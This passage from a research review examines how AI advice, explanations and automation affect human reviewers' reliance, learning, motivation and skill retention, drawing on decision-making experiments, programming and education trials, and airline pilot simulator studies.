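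Advice can occasionally make doctors think more. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians decided how to treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and 158 of them commented on the AI's role. Seven wrote that the advice made them think harder about a case or look at it again. One of them spent more time on the patient because it felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision. Five of the seven had received a single recommended treatment. Physicians who received several options complained of confusion when the AI suggested opposing treatments with similar confidence, and 23 of those who were told which options to avoid would have preferred to be told what to do. Seven comments are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that a plain recommendation can prompt a second look when it conflicts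 with the doctor's own view.

### Explanations written by language models

The explanations in the older studies were mostly highlights, numbers or short justifications. A language model can write a fluent paragraph supporting any recommendation, which has made explanations more persuasive but no easier to check.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test. It used real entries to a competition for social projects run by MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts according to Harvard D3, screened 48 entries and made 3,002 decisions to pass or reject. One group worked alone, one received only a recommendation from a language model, and one received the same recommendation with a written rationale. This is close to an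 ideal comparison of opaque and explained advice, except that the rationale might not describe how the model actually reached its recommendation.

Evaluators with AI were 19 percent more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, but the rationales brought no further improvement. But Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a revised version of the paper as finding that only recommendations without rationales improved the quality of decisions.

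Evaluators correctly rejected wrong recommendations less often when the recommendations came with a rationale. The researchers call such rejections productive overrides. The paper attributes the drop to evaluators "substituting persuasive text for independent verification", in a passage quoted by Wright. Average agreement would not have revealed the problem. According to a summary by the technology firm Okoone, evaluators agreed with the AI about 75 percent of the time with or without a rationale, compared with 54 percent for evaluators who never saw its recommendation.

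The researchers counted a decision as wrong if it disagreed with a panel of four experts, but even experts are guessing to some extent about early-stage ideas. Okoone also notes that the rationales led evaluators to pass fewer entries that the panel would have rejected. Part of the effect may therefore be a greater readiness to reject rather than a weaker ability to tell good ideas from bad ones. That shift might suit a bank screening for fraud, but not a competition looking for unusual ideas.

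Eye tracking provides more direct evidence about checking. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used it to study people working with an AI system that advises on hospital nurses' shift plans. When the advice came with an explanation, users looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they had to judge, so the explanation replaced some of the checking. Several users liked the explanations and said these made them more willing to act on the advice. But in this study, the explanations didn't measurably change how much advice users accepted or make them more confident.

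*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a larger experiment that varied how persuasive a language model's explanations were. The explanations made people rely somewhat more on an AI's predictions. They did not make people substantially more accurate than the predictions alone did, however persuasive they were, and there were early signs that the most persuasive versions made decisions worse.

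People also give up their own judgment when an answer is readily available. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. The questions were difficult and designed so that the AI's advice was wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44 percent without AI to 3 percent with it, and accuracy fell from 27 to 9 percent. The effect was similar whether people asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested.

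Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones led people to ask for advice less, follow it less and answer more accurately, as the cost-benefit model would predict. But they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. Because the advice was always wrong, these accuracy figures don't measure how people perform with a mostly reliable system. The results do show how readily people stop admitting that they cannot judge a case, which is a safeguard overseers need.

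Experiments on what some researchers call cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's judgment as their own, had similar results. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes the first experiment, in which 359 people in a laboratory and 81 online solved seven logic puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some worked alone and others could use a chatbot. Across all the experiments, which had 1,372 participants, people accepted faulty reasoning from the AI 73.2 percent of the time and overruled it 19.7 percent of the time, according to the news article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Logic puzzles are fairly easy to check, so most people who accepted the faulty reasoning probably did not try to check it.

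### Making people think before they accept

If people skip explanations because reading them takes effort, a designer can make it harder to accept advice without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) calls such designs cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor who is about to settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind.

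In one experiment, 199 people saw pictures of meals and had to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. One group worked without AI. Two groups saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also saw a note of the AI's confidence whenever it was low. The remaining three groups got the same explanation through a forcing design. One had to choose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another had to click a button to see it, and the third had to wait 30 seconds for it.

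The forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation immediately, but people still followed wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. On average, the designs were less helpful to people who do not enjoy demanding thought, who probably needed them most.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a milder approach, giving people only part of an explanation. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Participants received suggested solutions with no explanation, a full one or a partial one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. Users given a partial explanation have to work out the rest, and may find the error as they do.

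People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations work. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared several styles of explanation for an AI that predicts how a business process will turn out. Participants were most satisfied with simple rules. Counterfactual explanations, which say what would have to be different for the prediction to change, improved their performance, but participants found them less satisfying and harder to follow. An organisation that asked its reviewers which explanations they preferred might well choose ones that help them less.

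### When reasons help

Across these experiments, an explanation helps most when it lets people check the answer with less work than redoing the whole task, as the highlighted path in the maze studies does. When the explanation is a paragraph on why a project is unlikely to succeed, the evaluator still has to read the application to know whether the paragraph is right, and now has a plausible reason not to bother. The same is true of the reasoning text that some language models display before they answer. A proof whose steps readers can check one at a time makes errors easier to find, whereas a long argument that they can judge only by how convincing it seems mostly persuades them.

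Explanations can also reveal bias that an AI's answer alone cannot show. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as lenders using an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations showed that the AI marked down women or borrowers who were not white, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have earned them more. The Dutch officials who reviewed benefit applications had no explanations that could reveal such bias.

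But when their own bonus depended on repayment, some of Chan's participants asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They were more willing to see explanations that were purely financial or did not show the borrowers' demographics. In a further experiment, people also undervalued explanations that would have made their decisions more accurate. A system that provides explanations on request may therefore remain opaque to a reviewer who has an incentive to avoid them.

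Reviewers who check AI advice can still misjudge it. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanation highlighted gender instead of factors relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others, so seeing what the AI relied on did not help them tell whether its answer was wrong.

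## Experiments on what people learn from AI advice and how motivated they stay

Most experiments on overreliance do not retest people after the advice is removed. Those that do can show how much people learn from reviewing a correct answer, which the models of skill did not determine.

### Getting the answer and getting the reason

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, studied incidental learning, which is what people learn while doing something else. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on a single fact, such as avocados being high in fat, and each fact came up in three different questions. The first tested what people already knew, the second came with some form of help, and the third tested what they knew afterwards.

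Each participant received three forms of help, each on different facts. Two involved no AI. In one, participants learned after answering whether they were right, and in the other they also got a one-line explanation. The third form came from a simulated AI called the Meal Assistant, which worked differently in each experiment. Participants were told it was right most of the time. It was in fact always right, but they got no feedback on the answers they gave with its help.

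The researchers measured improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

$$c = \frac{s_{\text{later}} - s_{\text{before}}}{1 - s_{\text{before}}},$$

where $s$ is the share of correct answers. Someone who goes from 50 to 75 percent correct scores 0.5. (If the person gets worse, the divisor is $s_{\text{before}}$ instead.) The table gives the average for each experiment.

| What the AI provided | People | Improvement with the AI's help | Improvement later, without it | Later improvement after right-or-wrong feedback | Later improvement after feedback with an explanation |
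|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| The same, but only after the person had answered | 268 | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 221 | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's choices at the time. But people learned no more from a recommendation with an explanation than from hearing "Correct" or "Not quite". When the AI gave the explanation and left the choice to them, they learned about as much as they did from feedback with an explanation. A replication with 300 new participants (270 by the count in the paper's results section) had the same result.

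Gajos and Mamykina think that people who have an answer don't need to take in the reason for it. Someone who is told only that avocados are a significant source of fat has to work out what this means for the two meals. The idea came from research on navigation, in which people learned more from a map when it had no arrows showing them where to turn.

In the second experiment, making people answer before they saw the AI's advice did not help them learn more, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, which earlier work had found to reduce overreliance. People may have thought harder about what they already knew and then accepted or rejected the AI's answer without learning from it. A design that stops people from copying the AI's mistakes may therefore not improve their skill.

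The successful design also has limits. With only two meals to choose from, the explanation makes the answer almost obvious, while a doctor choosing among a dozen treatments would have much more left to work out. People who enjoy demanding thought also learned more from the design (0.388) than people who don't (0.255). The Meal Assistant never made a mistake, so the experiments did not test how people would handle a wrong explanation.

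People learned as much from explained AI recommendations as from answering alone and hearing whether they were right. Saying that these results show AI advice stops people from learning, as is often done, therefore goes a little too far. But people learned more when they answered alone and then heard why they were right or wrong. A trainee whose senior colleague used to go through each case afterwards would therefore lose a good deal if an AI supplied the answer beforehand instead, while one who never got such feedback would lose less.

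The experiments don't isolate the effect of opacity, because no group received a recommendation without a reason. People might have learned just as much from a bare recommendation, since someone told by an AI that the meal with avocado has more fat can guess why. The experiments do show that a true, short and readable reason isn't enough for people to learn when it comes with the answer.

### Explanations that start from a likely mistake

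The explanations might also have failed because they did not address what people were getting wrong. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, using a harder task. Participants chose the best of seven forms of exercise for an invented person, such as Natalie, a 62-year-old retiree who wants to build muscle and become more flexible.

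A unilateral explanation lists the reasons why pilates suits Natalie. In a contrastive explanation, the reader is told that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle but does less for flexibility. To find the likely mistake, the researchers trained a simple model on the choices of people who had done the task unaided. A language model then turned the differences between the two exercises into a paragraph.

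Participants did five tasks alone, then fourteen in one of five conditions, then five more alone. The simulated AI was right 71.4 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for people in preliminary studies. The analysis covered 628 people and adjusted their final scores for how well they did at the start.

| Condition | Correct afterwards, without AI | Wrong advice accepted | Felt competence | Felt autonomy |
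|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 | – | Lower | Higher |
| Unilateral explanation | 0.39 | 0.58 | Higher | Lower |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 0.41 | 0.54 | Higher | Higher |
| Contrast with the person's own answer, given first | 0.43 | 0.59 | Lower | Lower |
| Contrast with a predicted mistake | 0.47 | 0.58 | Higher | Higher |

People who saw a contrast with a predicted mistake learned more than people who saw a unilateral explanation, and were about as accurate while they had the AI. They also learned more than people who saw a contrast with a random exercise, but this difference was only marginally significant, so the benefit may come partly from seeing any two options side by side. People who saw unilateral explanations were seven points ahead of those without AI, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Receiving advice did not appear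 to make people worse in this experiment. People who worked alone got no feedback and seem to have learned little from fourteen rounds of practice.

This experiment also lacked a group that received recommendations without reasons, and that group's score would change the interpretation. If it had scored 0.32, all the learning would have come from the reasons. If it had scored 0.39, the unilateral explanations would have added nothing, and people would have learned only from seeing which exercise the AI chose. The experiment shows that the content of an explanation affects learning, but it doesn't show whether opaque advice is worse than advice with an ordinary explanation.

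Better skills did not make people better at resisting wrong advice. When the AI was wrong, participants chose the best exercise 14 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people who faced the same cases without AI. Buçinca and colleagues point to their design, in which the alternative in the contrastive explanation was wrong whenever the AI's suggestion was, so people were comparing two bad options. Giving their own answer first did not help either, perhaps because the AI then argued directly against it.

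Across the groups with AI, how competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned. Those with unilateral explanations felt as competent as those who saw a predicted mistake, although they did worse when working alone. An organisation therefore can't find out whether its reviewers are learning by asking them whether they feel capable.

### Programmers with an assistant that answers questions

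Choosing exercises for invented people is very different from most oversight work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) used a task closer to it, asking 52 software engineers to write two short programs with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could use a chat assistant that could write a complete, correct solution to either task. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

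The engineers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, and narrowest on reading code. Engineers without AI ran into more errors while working and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them this skill. Reviewers of AI-written code also need to find errors. The breakdown by question type was exploratory, however, and the quiz had only 14 questions.

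Opacity does not easily explain the lower scores, because the engineers could see the code and ask the assistant to explain any line. Of the 25 engineers whose sessions the researchers could analyse, 21 asked it to explain something. Scores varied widely depending on how people used the assistant.

| How the engineer used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
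| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix the code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve engineers in the top three rows average about 69 percent, roughly level with the group that had no AI. The other twelve average 33 percent. The engineers chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may have been more eager to learn or more skilled to begin with. For that reason, and because the groups are tiny, the gap doesn't establish that asking questions protects learning. Shen and Tamkin make no causal claim about the styles of working.

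The bottom row is the most interesting for oversight. These engineers sent between 5 and 15 requests each and took longer than anyone else, but the assistant did the diagnosing. A manager who measured time spent checking would have rated them highly.

The experiment used GPT-4o, an older model, in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents that write code on their own, because writing a question makes people think about the problem and agents require less of that. In one pilot study, about a quarter of participants used AI despite strict instructions not to, and the researchers ended up checking screen recordings. Employers who ask people to practise without AI may have the same problem.

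### Whether learning with AI lasts

The clearest evidence that the same AI model can have different effects on learning comes from schools. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils learning mathematics, in Turkey according to Knowledge at Wharton. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and a third with only textbooks and notes.

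Pupils with the ordinary chatbot got grades 48 percent higher than the third group during practice, but 17 percent lower in an exam without AI. Pupils with the hint-giving version did 127 percent better than the third group during practice and about the same in the exam. The hints prevented the harm, but pupils who had them learned no more mathematics than the third group. Pupils with AI overestimated how much they had learned.

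*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews this and other trials, whose results are mixed. The strongest evidence for lasting learning comes from a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Those who had an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the comparison group on a later supervised test without it, which would put the average AI user ahead of about 61 percent of that group. Most of the advantage remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

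By contrast, Liu and colleagues found in trials with 1,222 participants that AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had used traditional methods.

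The studies probably disagree partly because they compare AI with different alternatives. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports that, among 274 people practising mathematics, those who got ChatGPT's help gained 17 percent and those who got no help gained 1.85 percent. Barcaui's comparison group had its usual ways of studying, which is a harder standard to beat than no help.

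It also matters who does the work. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues that Fan describes, 968 people practised responding to others with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost a standard deviation on most measures. This resembles the feedback with an explanation that worked so well in Gajos and Mamykina's study. It reverses the usual arrangement in oversight, where the AI makes the attempt and the person comments on it.

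Leaving more of the work to people doesn't always help. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, the odds that students revised their work were about three times as high when they got specific instructions as when they got only prompts to reflect. Many novices couldn't turn the prompts into changes. A system that withholds answers from people who lack the basics may leave them stuck.

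Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. After ChatGPT came out, students on one learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their results on supervised retention tests fell while their unsupervised results rose, as one would expect if some of them were handing in the AI's work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found in records of competitive programmers that cohorts practised differently, in a way that fits AI-assisted practice, but could not establish that AI was the cause.

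Evidence from workplaces is mostly self-reported. Engineers surveyed for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said they read documentation and use debugging tools less when they work with AI, and that they learn fewer programming languages or learn them more superficially. Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning with AI tends to be shallower than learning through reading and trial and error. In 12 of the 13 accounts, they had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use. They still ask about business rules and overall design, but they may be losing the corrections that came with answers to their implementation questions.

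Some of these changes could be sensible. The engineers in the survey were also getting better at designing software and directing AI agents, and they don't need to memorise commands that an AI can supply. But neither study tested anyone without AI. Fan found no research of meaningful scale that recorded how people used general-purpose assistants and then tested the same people without AI to see what they had retained. The evidence that novices keep what they learned with AI therefore comes from trials, and the most encouraging result covers one week.

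### Motivation during and after AI use

An overseer may learn enough and still lose interest. Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four studies of this with more than 3,500 participants, according to Advisory Board's *The pros and cons of using generative AI at work* (2025). Participants did office writing, such as emails, Facebook posts and performance reviews. Some used ChatGPT for the first task but not the second, and others did both without it (Fortune, 2025).

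ChatGPT improved the work it was used for, but Shen and Tamkin note that the improvement did not carry over to later tasks that people did alone. Motivation fell, which the researchers attributed to people feeling disconnected from the work and not fully in charge of the result. This explanation fits self-determination theory's account of autonomy.

In a newer trial, researchers at Penn State and the University of Southern California had 270 professionals write without AI, collaborate actively with an AI, or passively let an AI do the writing. Compared with writing without AI, passive use lowered people's sense of ownership by 20 percent and their confidence in their own ability by 10 percent, and it made the work feel 10 percent less meaningful, HR Dive reports.

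Yet people enjoyed passive use. Penn State reports increases of up to 29 percent in enjoyment and satisfaction with the result on the first task. When these people went back to writing manually, their satisfaction with the result was 21 percent lower than that of people who had written manually from the start. People who had collaborated with the AI were partly protected from this drop. An employer who surveyed staff while they were using the AI would find them happy with it, and would see the drop in satisfaction only when they had to work without it.

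It is unclear how long such a drop lasts. Writing alone may feel worse only because it comes right after a task that took no effort, and people might recover within a day. But an overseer who takes over from an AI only occasionally would experience this contrast every time.

Other studies find no loss of motivation, or even a gain. In a 117-person trial by Yizhou Fan and colleagues (2025), people who used ChatGPT wrote better essays but monitored their own work less. ChatGPT had no detectable effect on their intrinsic motivation or knowledge. Both groups of engineers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment said they enjoyed the task, and enjoyment did not differ between the five conditions in the exercise experiment. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which university students became more motivated with AI than with conventional teaching.

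Differences in timing explain much of this conflict. The student studies measured how people felt about learning while they had AI support, and a struggling student may well feel more capable with it. Wu and colleagues asked how people felt about a different task once the support was gone, so the same person could show both results.

None of these experiments compared an AI that people could understand with one that they could not. A drafted email is about as easy to judge as any AI output, so motivation can fall without opacity. The exercise experiment comes closest to a test, since it varied the explanations and measured how much autonomy people felt. People felt less autonomy than the group without AI when they saw a single recommendation with its reasons, or when the AI criticised an answer they had already given. They felt as much autonomy as that group when they saw two options before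 deciding. All the groups with AI received reasons, so the difference must come from something else, most likely whether people felt they still had a choice to make.

### Novices who learn and experts who forget

A serious objection to using these experiments as evidence about overseers is that most participants were beginners. People who choose the right exercise 30 percent of the time have almost no skill to lose, so the experiments are about never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill in the first place. A radiologist with twenty years of practice might use AI every day without any comparable effect.

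The programming experiment weakens the objection somewhat. More than half of its participants had been coding for at least seven years, and those without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Even the experienced programmers were beginners with the library used in the experiment. Fan makes the general point that people are novices or experts only in relation to a particular subject. Reviewers of AI-written software regularly encounter libraries and designs they did not choose and have never used, so they are beginners at part of their job.

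The little evidence on motivation suggests that skilled people may have more to lose from AI help. A study of poetry reading in the University of Chicago's *Writing, Reading, and Thinking in the Age of AI* found that AI help improved the experience for novices and made it worse for experts. Readers who relied heavily on the AI interpreted the poems better but took less pleasure in them. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* likewise warns that stronger writers may suffer more when a system leaves them out of the creative part of the work. Poetry and creative writing attract people who like the activity itself, so an experienced claims reviewer might instead be relieved to have the help.

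The effect on skill could be better or worse for experts than for the participants in these experiments. Gajos and Mamykina consider it plausible that experts making important decisions would engage with AI advice more deeply than their participants did. Experts can also relate an explanation to cases they remember. But they have more to forget, and may forget it only after months or years of letting a machine do the work.

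## Airline pilots in simulator tests and accident reports

Airline pilots have relied on automation for decades, so they are good subjects for studying what experts forget. In a classic early study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling the steps of a procedure, picturing where the aircraft was, calculating in their heads and recognising abnormal situations.

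A working airline pilot rarely stops for that long, but automation can now do both kinds of work. The autopilot steers and the autothrottle sets engine power. When the pilot steers by hand, a flight director on the display shows which way to go. A flight management computer stores the route and guides the aircraft from one point to the next, and another system warns of faults. The pilots mostly check that everything is going to plan.

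### What pilots forget while they keep flying

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (breaking off the landing and climbing away) in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, with different amounts of automation. A copilot working for the researchers did routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

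The 16 pilots made few serious errors when flying with both the autopilot and the flight director off, although only two said they ever practised this. During arrivals, they went off course on one of 48 occasions and strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude on five of 48. With the autopilot on, they never went off course and strayed that far from their altitude once. These differences could be due to chance.

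The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight management computer. They had to use radio beacons, which they had all learned to do in training but none still practised. Seven of the 16 misjudged where they had to break off the approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot finished without any such error. Nearly all of them could still operate the radio equipment, but they had trouble consulting the chart, working out where they were and seeing what had to happen next.

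The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly switching off the warnings that would normally identify them.

| Fault | Said that something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Consequence | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lags | 100% | 69% | 75% left their assigned altitude | 81% |
| Pilot's heading indicator is off | 94% | 63% | 38% left their assigned heading | 56% |
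| All airspeed readings are wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning | 94% |

Almost everyone noticed a problem, but with the first two faults about a third of the pilots did not look at the working instruments elsewhere in the cockpit. All five who failed to compare altimeters flew to the wrong altitude. The stall warning sounds when the wings are about to lose lift. With the airspeed fault, half the pilots set it off no more than twice, and the other half set it off between 4 and 13 times. Pilots who sometimes practised puzzling faults in their regular training did no better, perhaps because airline training covers only a few familiar ones.

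About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were unrelated to it 20.0 percent of the time on autopilot, 11.7 percent when they steered by hand with the flight director, and 6.9 percent in fully manual flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76). Mind wandering did not correlate significantly with errors in hand flying.

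Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots retain their mental skills by paying attention. A pilot who checks each new course against the chart while the computer navigates is still practising navigation, but one who thinks about something else is not. The models of skill loss left open how much people learn from confirming correct work. If Casner and colleagues are right, the amount depends on attention, so a disengaged pilot would lose skill even with the same number of hours in the cockpit.

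The correlations can't establish that order of events. Pilots with weak navigation skills may find it harder to follow what the computer is doing, and their attention may wander as a result. Some people may also be less attentive in general, which would affect both measures. The researchers tested each pilot on a single day and had no earlier scores for comparison. With 16 pilots, the true correlation with navigation errors could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.8.

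Opacity does not obviously explain why pilots' thoughts wandered, either. Few automated systems are easier to understand than the flight management computer, which shows the aircraft's position and planned course on a map. The map may even make it easier for pilots to stop thinking about navigation, an effect Bainbridge feared from displays that take no effort to read.

### Why other studies found weaker hand flying

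Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, reported worse results. Thirty airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without a briefing and without the autothrottle, flight director, computer or map. An examiner graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, with 4 as the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate. Average grades ranged from less than 2.4 for holding (circling in a set pattern while waiting) to 3.2 for take-off.

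All 30 pilots had agreed, at least somewhat, that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an instrument approach and a missed approach in this way. Most said their skills had declined, but their answers did not correlate with their grades. Gillen had no earlier grades for these pilots, but they must once have met the standard to get their certificates, so a decline is the most likely explanation.

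Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. With the simulator's autopilot disabled, the pilots had to follow a radio beam down to the runway by hand. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers strayed beyond the licensing limits. The captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days and the first officers 16.6. But the captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft.

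*Flying the Needles* (2016) improved on this comparison by testing 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups, with captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than time since flight school or total hours flown. Ebbatson and colleagues had earlier found that manual flying in the preceding weeks mattered more than career experience.

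The full title of *Flying the Needles* attributes the loss of skill to automation, but its comparison mainly supports the narrower claim that pilots lose skill when they practice less. Short-haul pilots also fly highly automated aircraft, but they land more often because their flights are shorter. Long-haul pilots would make few landings even without an autopilot. Veillette's 1995 experiment, which Haslbeck and colleagues describe, is more direct evidence about automation. Pilots accustomed to automated aircraft strayed significantly further from the ideal path than pilots accustomed to conventional ones, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

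Much of the disagreement with Casner and colleagues comes from how the studies counted errors. Casner and colleagues recorded a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale. Haslbeck and colleagues measured every deviation and applied the licensing limit of one dot on the scale. A slightly rusty pilot could pass the first test and fail the second. Casner and colleagues also found some rustiness, but few errors that would have mattered on a real flight.

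The samples differed too. Casner's pilots had volunteered, and confident pilots may be more willing to volunteer. The airline in Haslbeck's study scheduled randomly chosen pilots for the simulator as part of their work. Gillen's pilots had no map, so they had to navigate while flying. They did worst at holding, which requires a pilot to track position and timing as well as steer, so some of their poor grades may be due to losing the same mental skills as Casner's pilots.

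Gillen found no difference between pilots of large and small airliners, although large airliners make far fewer landings. With 12 pilots in one group and 18 in the other, the study could easily have missed a difference. The pilots of large airliners also had more experience with older, less automated aircraft, which may have made up for some of the missing practice.

None of these researchers varied how well the pilots could understand the automation. Lack of practice is enough to explain what they found.

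### Forgetting how the automation works

Opacity matters more directly when pilots need to use or correct the automation. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tested 24 pilots on a simulated flight from Phoenix to Los Angeles. Eight were flying regularly, eight had last flown 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight 12 to 24 months earlier.

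One of the things pilots forgot most easily was how the flight management computer, autopilot, autothrottle and mode displays work together. Pilots who had been away longest were more likely to select the wrong automatic mode, and some couldn't remember how to get the one they wanted. They still knew the basic principles of flight and the terrain around Phoenix. When eleven of the pilots who had been away returned about five months later, two forgot to arm the automatic approach. One of those two flew through the radio beam and didn't notice until the controller asked about it.

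Lost practice can therefore cause opacity as well as result from it. A pilot who understands an autopilot well may find it opaque a year later, even though it has not changed. One likely reason why knowledge of the automatic modes fades first is that the rules linking them are largely a designer's choice. A pilot who forgets why an aircraft slows down can use physics to work it out, but cannot work out what a button does in a particular mode that way.

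The study measured the effect of not flying, however, so it does not show that people lose this knowledge while using automation every day. It had only four pilots per group for each type of aircraft, and it relied heavily on the researchers' coding of what the pilots said. Half of the pilots programmed a holding pattern incorrectly, with no difference between the groups, so pilots who fly regularly may also lack knowledge of functions they seldom use, whether they forgot it or never learned it.

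Pilots seem to learn much of what they know about automatic flight systems on the job. In a 2012 study described in *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015), 60 percent of pilots said they had needed about three months of airline flying to feel comfortable with their understanding of the automatic flight system. They estimated that about 42 percent of what they had learned about it came from this experience rather than the classroom.

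Pilots may need the most understanding when flight is partly automated. During missed approaches, the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study strayed from their assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions when they steered by hand with the autothrottle and flight director on, but on only 2 of 32 when they flew fully manually. The researchers attributed the 12 deviations to the fast pace of this phase of flight, but the pace was the same in both conditions. They wrote about similar errors during arrivals that pilots may not fully understand the autothrottle when the autopilot is off.

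### Whether flying by hand helps pilots notice problems

If automation lets pilots' minds wander, they might notice problems sooner when flying by hand. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van Den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 airline pilots at Delft University of Technology, in a moving simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft. Either an engine gradually failed or ice built up on the aircraft, and no display announced the problem. Each pilot faced both problems once in manual flight and once in automated flight.

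Pilots noticed the ice slightly sooner when flying by hand, though the difference was only marginally significant, and they noticed the engine failure no sooner. Some pilots flying by hand were slow to notice problems, apparently because they had been correcting for them without realising it. Being actively involved in a task can therefore hide a problem from the person doing it.

In automated flight, pilots most often noticed the ice from the movement of the control column. The simulator's autopilot moved the pilot's own column as it steered, so pilots could see it working harder. This simple form of transparency shows the autopilot's actions in a form pilots already know how to read, although it does not explain the reasons for them.

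### Asiana 214

A crash in San Francisco shows how a misunderstanding and poor monitoring can together contribute to an accident. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul with 307 people on board, struck a seawall just short of the runway. Three passengers died. The weather was clear and the aircraft had no faults. The captain flying was still training on the 777, and the captain supervising him was on his first flight as an instructor. A third pilot was observing.

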